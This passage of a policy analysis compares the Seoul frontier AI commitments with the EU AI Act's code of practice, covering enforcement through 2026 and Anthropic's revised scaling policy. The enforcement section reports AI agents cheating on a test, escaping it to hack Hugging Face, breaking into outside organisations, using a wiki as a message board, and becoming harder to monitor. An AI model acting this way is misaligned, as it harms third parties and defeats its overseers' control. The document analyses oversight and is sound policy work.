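There is some evidence that these additions are useful. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 possible measures. Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information ranked as most effective, with 70% to 91% agreement depending on the risk. Independent audits before release got 62% to 87%. At least 91% of the experts thought each measure was technically feasible. These are opinions given before the code took effect. The code also requires less than an independent audit before release, since outside evaluators test the model but the company decides what the results mean.

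### Paragraph IV and Measure 4.2

Both texts contain a promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous.

| | Seoul, paragraph IV | EU code, Measure 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company promises | To "set out explicit processes they intend to follow" | To "only proceed" if it finds the risks acceptable |
| What it may not do otherwise | "Develop or deploy" the model | Develop it, make it available on the market or use it |
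| Test | Remaining risks "stay below the thresholds" | Each risk, and the overall risk, is "acceptable" |
| Who applies the test | The company | The company |
| When the rule takes effect | When risks meet or exceed a threshold | Also when they foreseeably soon will be unacceptable |
| If safeguards are not enough | No development or deployment "at all" | No separate rule, but the company still may not proceed |
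| Models already on sale | Not mentioned | Restrict, withdraw or recall "as necessary" |

Paragraph IV mostly commits a company to setting out a process in writing. A company that published a good process and then ignored it would have met most of that commitment, though it would break paragraph VI, which requires it to adhere to the earlier paragraphs. Measure 4.2 governs the decision whether to proceed with a model. It also applies before a model has crossed the risk threshold, and it covers a model that turns out to be dangerous after a year on the market.

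The Seoul wording is blunter in one respect. If no safeguard works, the company gives up the model. Under Measure 4.2, the company restricts or withholds the model, adds safeguards and assesses it again, with no point at which it has to stop trying. It may not proceed in the meantime, so the result should be much the same. But the specific steps in Measure 4.2 are about keeping a model off the market, and none of them requires a company to halt a training run, even though the measure's opening sentence covers development.

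Seoul thresholds mark the point where a risk becomes "intolerable" without adequate safeguards, while the code's test is whether a risk is "acceptable". British safety regulation has a category between the two, for risks that people tolerate only while operators keep working to reduce them. On that reading, the code's standard is higher. However, the code's glossary does not define "acceptable", and each company writes its own criteria, so a company could set the same limit under both texts.

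A company might set its limit at a model that can guide novices through all five stages of making a virus, then build one that can guide them through four. Under the Seoul commitments, the company explains how it chose that limit and proceeds. Under the code, it has to add a safety margin, justify why the risk at four stages is acceptable, and send its reasoning to the AI Office. If it still concludes that the model is below the limit, it can start selling the model the same day.

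Both documents therefore have the same rule about who decides, but under the code someone else reads the decision, and the Commission can fine a company that fails in its legal duties. Code signatories also have less freedom to rewrite the rule. The Seoul preamble lets a company revise even its promise to stop, whereas a code signatory can adjust its tiers but can't amend Measure 4.2. The AI Office appears to tolerate clauses on careless rivals in exceptional circumstances, which weakens this advantage somewhat.

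### Less for the public and home governments

In Seoul, companies promised to be transparent with the public unless they had a reason to withhold something. Measure 10.2 reverses this default by requiring companies to publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A company whose models are all "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model doesn't have to publish a summary of its framework. The chapter also doesn't require any company to publish incident reports.

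The code retreats most clearly from the Seoul commitments on public disclosure. Outsiders have done nearly all the checking of the Seoul promises, using published documents. SaferAI could not have scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria if the companies had released only two-page summaries. Under the code, the AI Office has the documents but also has to do most of the checking.

The Seoul commitments still apply to a company that also signed the code. It is expected to publish its framework under the commitments and to give the AI Office an unredacted copy under the code. If it stopped publishing, it would break only the Seoul commitments, which nobody enforces. A company that signed only the code may not have to publish anything.

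The code also drops the Seoul commitments' provision that home governments should advise on thresholds where appropriate. It requires a company only to describe whether and how outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead. Officials do have some input earlier, when the company lists possible risks. Under Measure 2.1, it must take into account relevant information from the AI Office, its scientific panel, or other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. That information may add a risk to the list, but the company still decides how much of that risk to accept.

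Little may have changed in practice. Stelling and colleagues gave almost every company a zero for seeking outside guidance on how much risk to accept, so most home governments were probably not influencing thresholds anyway. The code also omits the Seoul provision on aligning thresholds with international agreements, but governments had not agreed on any thresholds.

### The eight practices in the Seoul preamble

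The Safety and Security chapter omits some of the eight practices that the Seoul signatories affirmed, but other parts of the AI Act cover a few of those it omits.

| Practice | EU chapter | Elsewhere in the AI Act | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Testing by staff and outside evaluators | Article 55 requires adversarial testing | Stricter |
| Information sharing | Reports to the AI Office, with sharing between companies only encouraged | Article 55 requires incident reports | Stricter |
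| Security for model weights | Commitment 6 | Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity | Stricter |
| Incentives for outsiders to find flaws | Bug bounties and reporting channels | – | Equal |
| Marking AI-generated content | No duty | Article 50 requires machine-readable marks | Stricter |
| Public reports on capabilities, limits and suitable uses | Summaries where necessary | Article 53 requires documents for officials and business customers | Looser |
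| Priority for research on societal risks | Encouragement to advance safety methods | – | Absent |
| AI for the world's greatest challenges | No duty | – | Absent |

Article 50's marking requirement is broader than the Seoul pledge, which covers only audio and visual content. It applies, with some exceptions, to companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video, whether or not they have a frontier model.

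Public reporting is the more serious gap. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that under Article 53 providers must keep technical documentation for companies that build on their models and, on request, for the authorities. Providers must also publish a summary of their training content. So the Act guarantees the public some information about a model's training content but none about its capabilities.

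The code leaves out two Seoul practices, "prioritize research" and "help address the world's greatest challenges", but loses little by doing so. A company can claim to pursue either aim with almost any project, and an official could hardly test the claim.

The Seoul pledge on security is slightly wider than the EU chapter in one respect, because it doesn't exempt models less capable than one anybody can download. But such a model would often no longer meet the Seoul definition of frontier AI.

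### Which risks and which models

Systemic risk, the code's term, covers more subjects than severe risk, the Seoul term, which each signatory defines for itself. Besides the four risks the code specifies, a company must look for others under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples the company must consider include damage to the environment, economic insecurity, child sexual abuse material and harm to animals ("non-human welfare").

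But to count as systemic under the EU code, a risk must also be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The Seoul commitments have no comparable market requirement. If people could use a model to manipulate voters in Brazil, a company could argue that the harm was outside the code, even though it might well count as severe under the Seoul commitments. This difference matters less for a virus, which would not stay in one country.

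Companies have less say over which models are covered under the AI Act than under the Seoul commitments. A Seoul signatory decides whether it has a frontier model, but under the Act a provider whose model passes the computing threshold has to prove that the model is an exception. The European Commission will not accept safeguards as proof, because a model with good filters still poses risks that its provider has to manage. The Commission also expects providers to estimate a model's training compute before the main training run begins.

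The pledge is also wider because it covers frontier "models or systems", where a system is a finished product such as a chatbot with its filters and tools. The EU chapter applies only to models, although companies have to consider the systems people will foreseeably build with them.

The Seoul commitments cover a company's frontier models everywhere, while the EU AI Act applies only to models that reach the EU market. If a developer supplies a model to a customer outside the EU and the customer builds it into a product for the EU market, the Commission still treats the developer as the model's provider, unless the developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU. A company can therefore avoid the Act's duties for a model, but not its Seoul commitments, by keeping the model off the EU market.

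The Act also gives companies until 2 August 2027 to comply for general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 (European Commission, 2025). In their statement on the code, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs mention OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus as examples of the models concerned. Both were already on sale by 2 August 2025, so the later deadline applies to them. Because the Commission treats later versions from the same large training run as one model, a company might argue that the later deadline also covers an update to an old model.

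### Models used only inside a company

A company can use a model internally to write code or run experiments for months before selling it, or never sell it at all. *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary (Pistillo, 2025), reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. The Seoul text leaves open whether such internal use counts as deployment.

The code is clearer about models that a company later sells in the EU. The Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and the duty to manage systemic risks covers the whole lifecycle. The glossary by Samwald and colleagues defines "use" to include use by the company itself, so Measure 4.2 forbids a company from using a model internally if the risks are unacceptable. The company must also describe in its Model Report how it has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate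 other models.

The code's weak point is timing, because the full assessment and the Model Report aren't due until the model goes on sale, so a company can rely on lighter tests to decide whether earlier internal use is safe. If the code had applied to GPT-4, officials might have waited six months for a full account of a model that OpenAI's staff were already using.

It is much less certain whether the Act covers a model that never goes on sale. The main clues are in recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, which ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems* reproduces:

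- A model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service.
- The duties do not apply to a model used for purely internal processes, if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.
- Models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties.
- The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

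The rule on systemic risk seems to override the exemption for internal processes. European Commission officials said in the Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that the exemption did not apply to models with systemic risk. But the exclusion for research could still exempt much of the internal use of these models, since AI companies use their best unreleased models largely for research and development.

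Pistillo argues that the Act applies to many internal models. Companies usually build a model into a system with tools and access to company data before giving it to staff. Under the Act, a provider puts a system into service when it supplies the system "for own use in the Union", and under recital 97 the model inside would then count as placed on the market. Pistillo adds that it would be odd for the Act to cover weaker systems used in-house but exclude the most capable ones.

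The opposing case begins with Article 2, which sets the Act's scope. It refers to putting systems into service, but for models it refers only to placing them on the market, so lawmakers may have meant to leave internal models out. Pistillo also considers a broader argument, that any business use of a model places it on the market, but finds it less persuasive because it stretches the ordinary meaning of the words.

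Article 2 also exempts models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. To interpret "scientific", Pistillo draws on EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small controlled experiments, using less than a tonne of a substance a year, from research aimed at products or larger-scale production. By analogy, a model that researchers train to study deception in the laboratory would be exempt, but one that helps build the company's next product would not. The analogy is reasonable, but AI research has no obvious equivalent of the one-tonne limit, and a court need not accept the comparison.

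Location also matters. The Act probably doesn't cover a model that only staff in California use and whose results stay there. The argument for applying it is stronger if colleagues in Dublin also use the model or its output. Pistillo concludes that the question is still open. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if the company's internal use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

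*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act's scope because it stays in-house. The question became practical when the AI Office asked OpenAI for information about the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, and asked Anthropic about an incident in which a model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

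Under Pistillo's reading, tests that a company runs before it uses a model, even internally, arguably fall outside the Act. If the company later sells the model in the EU, the duties that cover the model's whole lifecycle give the AI Office a stronger basis for asking about those tests. If the company never sells it there, the AI Office would have to rely on the disputed reading of recital 97.

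## Signature, legal effect and enforcement, August 2025 to December 2026

Article 55 of the AI Act binds every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether or not the provider has signed the code. Signing changes how a company shows that it complies and how many questions it can expect from the AI Office.

### What a signature changes

A signatory can show that it meets its Article 55 duties by following the code's Safety and Security chapter. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the code, officials will then focus on whether the signatory adheres to it. Without the code, they would have to decide case by case whether a company's methods satisfy a law that only requires it to "assess and mitigate" risks.

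A company that doesn't sign the code has to prove compliance in some other way. It must tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and explain how they meet the Act's requirements, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the measures in the code. Officials may therefore still use the code to assess a company that hasn't signed it. The company may also get more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works.

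The code states that signing it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. If Tamarisk, the invented developer of Heron, followed every measure but failed to reduce an obvious danger from its model, the Commission could still find that it had breached Article 55. If Tamarisk never looked for outside evaluators, it would break the code, but the Commission couldn't fine it for that alone, because the fines are for breaches of the Act. Tamarisk would then have to show that its own tests were good enough, without relying on the code.

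Signing may also reduce a fine, since the Act requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount. When the Commission confirmed the code as a compliance tool on 1 August 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

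Signatories can withdraw from the code at any time, and if the AI Office updates it, each company decides whether to sign the new version. But a company that withdraws is still bound by Article 55, whereas it would have no legal duty under the Seoul commitments after leaving them.

The AI Office also acknowledged that companies would need time to put some measures in place, such as those on cybersecurity, and said it would not necessarily treat it as a breach if they had only partly implemented these measures at first.

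### Which Seoul signatories signed the code

Nine of the twenty Seoul signatories had signed at least the Safety and Security chapter by September 2026, according to the European Commission's list. The table also shows which of them had published a safety framework by December 2025, based on METR's count.

| | Signed the code | Did not sign the code |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI (Safety and Security chapter only) | G42, Magic, Meta, Naver, NVIDIA |
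| No framework on METR's list | IBM, Mistral AI | 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

Mistral missed the only deadline in the Seoul commitments, which nobody could enforce. If Mistral has a model with systemic risk, the code requires it to write a framework and give it to the AI Office, though the public might never see the document. The Commission can investigate if Mistral cannot show that it manages the model's risks.

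The nine companies are all based in the United States, Canada or France. No Chinese, South Korean or Emirati company has signed, so the code has a narrower geographical reach than the pledge. Some of the eleven companies that haven't signed may have had no reason to, because they don't offer a general-purpose model in the EU. Those with no model above the systemic-risk threshold would have gained little from signing the Safety and Security chapter.

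Thirteen other companies have signed the code without joining the Seoul commitments. They include Aleph Alpha, a German developer, and Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators. Many of them probably have no model with systemic risk, so the Safety and Security chapter would not apply to them unless they chose to follow it. The number of signatories is therefore a poor guide to how many companies follow the chapter.

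The list has also shrunk, from about 26 names on the first day (Euronews, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, 2025) to 21 full signatories and xAI in September 2026. Some small firms, such as Accexible, are no longer on it, but all the large developers that signed at the start still are.

### Why Meta refused and xAI signed one chapter

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the code. He argued that it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act.

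The second complaint has some basis, because Article 55 does not mention safety frameworks, risk tiers or board committees. The chairs would answer that a company can hardly assess and mitigate risks without something similar. The complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because a company outside the code has to guess which other measures will satisfy the Commission. Meta was willing to write its own rules, since it had published a safety framework on time for the Paris summit, but it would not accept the EU's version.

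xAI accepted the Safety and Security chapter and rejected the other two. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the company acknowledged that part of the code promoted safety. It called the requirements in other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". xAI now has to prove by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

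This is a surprising choice for a company with one of the weaker safety frameworks, because the chapter it signed is by far the most demanding of the three. It suggests that copyright was a bigger obstacle than risk management for some developers. Google signed all three chapters but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences.

Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta refused, which shows that a large American company could decline. But the Commission had openly told companies that those that did not sign might face more questions, so they were under some pressure to sign.

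### The timetable and the Digital Omnibus

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models that reach the EU market from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |

For the first year, companies had legal duties that the Commission could not enforce. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, describes the AI Office's approach during that period as very cooperative.

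The Digital Omnibus, the EU's amending law of July 2026, postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The law also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. That ban took effect in December 2026, according to the European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*.

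The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules but not the rules for models, a contrast Cornelißen (2026) draws in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, a German report on the Commission's powers. Companies that had hoped for more time under Article 55 did not get it. The main change for the code was the end of formal approval by the Commission.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission, rather than national authorities, supervises providers of general-purpose models through the AI Office. It has four main powers, which apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are.

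| Article of the AI Act | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | Require a company to meet its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The two limits on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Above that, the percentage sets the maximum, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory pay €15 million, or 30% of its turnover.

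The Commission can fine a company for giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer to a request for information, or for refusing access to a model, even if the model is not dangerous. These fines matter because officials know much less than the company does, and the threat of a fine gives the company a reason to answer carefully.

The Commission would normally go through several steps before using its strongest powers. If a company ignores a first request for information, the Commission can send a second, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Cornelißen explains that officials usually hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before ordering measures under Article 93. During these talks, the company can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

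That last step is the most direct way for a voluntary promise to become legally binding on one company. For example, a developer might promise after an accident to test its models only on computers with no internet connection. If the Commission made that promise binding, the developer could no longer drop it from the next version of its safety framework.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. It asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they were complying with EU copyright rules. These included companies that had not published the required summary of their training data.

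Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, described the safety questions to Euractiv. They covered:

- how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model
- how much access outside evaluators get, and what companies do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how companies monitor the use of a model after its release

These subjects closely match parts of the Safety and Security chapter, including the security measures that treat AI models as possible insiders. The questions therefore let the AI Office check what signatories were doing under the code and learn what other companies were doing instead.

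Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said the Commission had not asked every provider, because it had already been in close dialogue with some for months. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. It is therefore unclear whether Meta has had to answer more questions than the companies that signed.

The AI Office also opened three channels for outsiders to report problems, described in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Any person or company can use the first to complain about a suspected breach. The second is for "downstream" providers, the companies that build products on someone else's model, if they think the model's developer has not met its duties. The third lets people who work with AI providers report possible breaches confidentially.

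The code's chairs had asked for the whistleblower channel. Employees can now report a problem safely if the system keeps their identity secret, but a confidential channel does not protect an employee in California whose manager works out who sent the report.

### The Hugging Face incident and the duty to report

Two OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a test. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, called the hack the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's live systems. It was also an early chance to see whether the company responsible for a serious incident would report it to the AI Office.

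In this case OpenAI notified the AI Office. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, nonetheless complained that the EU had learned of the matter from a company blog post. Both accounts can be true if the notification reached Brussels after the blog post, though Benifei may not have known about the notification.

Two other incidents involving OpenAI's agents came to light in September, and the company's record on those is less clear.

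| Incident | How it became public | Did OpenAI report it to the AI Office? |
|---|---|---|
| Hack of Hugging Face | OpenAI disclosed it in July 2026 | Yes |
| Use of a German-language wiki as a message board | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | Accounts differ |
| Activity on RubyGems, a software registry, in May | Independent security researchers revealed it on 11 September | Not by 18 September |

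Cornelißen writes that the Commission confirmed to Reuters on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a report on the wiki incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published eleven days later, lists the incident among those OpenAI did not report. Perhaps OpenAI filed only after the story broke. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before confirming it.

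The date matters because companies have to report serious incidents promptly. Regnier warned them that a report was "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures they planned to take.

In the RubyGems case, the researchers said OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this, and that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. If OpenAI was right, it probably had nothing serious to report. Euractiv suggested that the company might be interpreting its duty to report narrowly, since the only incident it had clearly reported was the worst one.

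The Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention hacking, so it can be read narrowly. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, which makes it harder for a signatory such as OpenAI to argue that a successful attack on another company doesn't count. But neither text sets a clear threshold for how serious an attempted attack must be before it has to be reported.

The greater weakness is that the company makes the first judgement. If it decides that an incident was harmless, the AI Office may never see evidence that it was not. Outsiders found the activity on RubyGems by chance, about four months after it took place. Requiring companies to report near misses and disputed cases would reduce this problem, but it would give the AI Office many more reports to read.

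OpenAI disclosed further cases of unexpected behaviour in mid-September and announced an internal process for reporting incidents faster. Researchers, journalists and employees had put pressure on the company, as had Brussels, so the AI Act was only partly responsible for these steps.

### From questions to possible investigations

On 11 September 2026 Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall AI models in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that officials had not previously mentioned a possible recall in connection with particular incidents.

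A recall would be an awkward remedy here. It takes a model off the market, but the Hugging Face hack happened during an internal test, and a company can keep testing models it isn't selling. The threat of a recall could still work, because losing European customers would cost the company more than making its tests safer.

The Commission chose to ask for more information first. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Anthropic was included because one of its models had broken into three outside organisations during testing.

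In November the Commission asked both companies for further details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Uuk (2026) summarises these questions in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, a Future of Life Institute bulletin.

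On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or in January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a spokesperson's reply that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. By then the Commission had announced no formal proceedings or fines against any provider of a general-purpose model.

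Any case would have to deal with the disputed research exemption. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This argument would not require showing that the test itself broke the law, but it depends on the duty to assess risks applying before a model goes on sale, which the companies would probably contest.

The Hugging Face hack happened in July, when OpenAI already had duties under Article 55 but the Commission could not yet enforce them. The Commission would have a stronger case over failures after 2 August, such as weak containment that a company had still not fixed or a misleading answer to one of the new requests.

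### Can the AI Office check what companies tell it?

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan. The chairs of the code had asked for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. If there are 5 to 15 providers, as the chairs expected, the evaluation unit has two to seven people per provider. They have to read frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports and also test models, although colleagues elsewhere in the AI Office share some of the work.

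In November 2026, The Future Society and two other non-profits, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, made a related criticism in an open letter to EU leaders. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for example on computing power and test results. Uuk reports that they also wanted the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

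More staff would not solve the whole problem, because companies' evidence is hard to compare. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous request during a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This is cautious, but another company could count refusals as failures.

The difference can be large. Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 dangerous questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and refuses the other 60. It scores 90% under OpenAI's method and 30% under the opposite method. An official who saw only the two scores might think they came from very different models.

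Martino Lena also mentions that OpenAI released Astra even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and treated its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Whether that was acceptable is partly a judgement about how much uncertainty to accept, so an official can't settle it by running a better test.

The Commission's defenders have several answers. Regnier said the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore", and the first requests went out within weeks. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing and can draw on other EU bodies. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A small team doesn't have to examine everything if companies risk fines for misleading it, and signatories have already agreed to hand over most of the documents it needs.

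These answers are fairly convincing on staffing. The AI Office rejected the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered, so someone had evidently read them closely enough to see what was missing. Nobody had the authority to demand the missing material under the Seoul commitments. But four months of letters show only that the AI Office can ask good questions. It has not yet had to defend a finding against a company that has far more engineers than it does and a legal reason to dispute every test.

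The answers are weaker on comparability. A request for documents yields only the measurements the company chose to make. The Commission could get comparable results by running the same tests on several companies' models under Article 92, but that takes skilled staff and computing power, so the two shortages make each other worse. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories, which would give officials a closer view of how companies choose what to measure. Martino Lena considers such access necessary but not sufficient.

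## How companies changed their frameworks after the code

Most companies that already had a safety framework in July 2025 would have had to expand it to meet the code. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) applies the code's requirements to an imaginary developer. METR updated it to match the final code in August 2025 and revised it in November to cover SB 53, a new Californian law on frontier AI. A key in the November version shows which passages come from the code, which from SB 53 and which from neither.

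### What a typical framework had to add

A company with a typical framework would mainly have needed to add lighter tests during development, a risk tier above its current models, a safety margin, a wider search for risks, and access for outside evaluators after release. METR suggested running the lighter tests whenever effective compute doubled, before a model got new tools, and before the company relied on it for significant internal work.

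METR also drafted a sample tier for cyberattacks. A model reaches it by succeeding half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company needs level 3 security on RAND's scale. Before releasing it, the company has to check the identity of anyone who wants its advanced hacking features. The code prescribes none of these details, and METR invited companies to choose others.

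METR did not believe that its example was state of the art or would reduce risks to acceptable levels. The code requires both, so a company could copy every heading in the example and still not comply.

Many frameworks had also left out manipulation. Google DeepMind added it in version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, and extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of its models. xAI replaced its February draft with a full framework in August. The timing is consistent with the code having influenced these changes, but both companies may have planned them anyway.

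### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic made the most disputed revision. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept risks acceptable. If Anthropic couldn't build the safeguards in time, it would have to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment.

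Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| What a model could do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards | Make a strong argument that small groups will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
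| Help expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes | Apply similar safeguards to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-resourced teams, probably with level 4 security on RAND's scale |
| Sabotage its developer's work, for example by tampering with the training of later models | Report on its abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Make a strong argument that it will not do so |
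| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Pursue security projects, log all critical development work and test the model's alignment | Make a strong argument covering hostile states, company insiders and the AI itself |

The two columns nearly match in the first row, where the safeguards already exist, but diverge as the models become more dangerous. For example, Anthropic recommends level 4 security but does not promise to reach it alone.

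Anthropic added two kinds of public document. The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that the company will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. It will try not to lower goals just because it can't meet them. By April 2026 Anthropic had achieved two of the goals by launching a set of ambitious security projects and finishing an internal report on data retention.

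The second is a Risk Report, due every three to six months. In it, Anthropic assesses the overall risk from its public models and from any internal models that pose significantly more risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

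Anthropic must have outsiders review a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed information that a reader would need to judge the report's conclusions. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework defines a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. In February 2026 Anthropic said none of its models yet required such a review, though it was already running trials of the process.

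### When Anthropic would still delay a model

Anthropic retained a promise to delay developing and releasing highly capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

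Neither promise would apply if Anthropic and two rivals were all a few weeks from a highly capable model and one of the rivals had poor safeguards. Anthropic would not be clearly ahead, and not all of its competitors would be careful. A pause would harm Anthropic most in this case, which may well be the most likely one. Anthropic called a race against careless developers "likely enough that we want to prepare for it".

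### Anthropic's reasons

The main reason Anthropic gave is a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the developer that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

In its announcement, Anthropic also admitted that its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, and uncertain evidence made that harder.

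The third reason was practical. RAND had said that its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the levels' purpose.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, adds a reason based on incentives. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a motive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

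### Was it a broken promise?

Some critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe its commitment was firmer than it was. Williams and Freund conclude that the old footnote on careless rivals made every commitment conditional in principle, but that Anthropic gave the impression that it would pause regardless and did not correct it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, described the old promises to pause as "implied", but others insist that they were stronger than that.

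The timing supports the critics' argument. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold for doing the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had dealt with the risks of a misaligned model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and that requirement. In its defence, Anthropic had already voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

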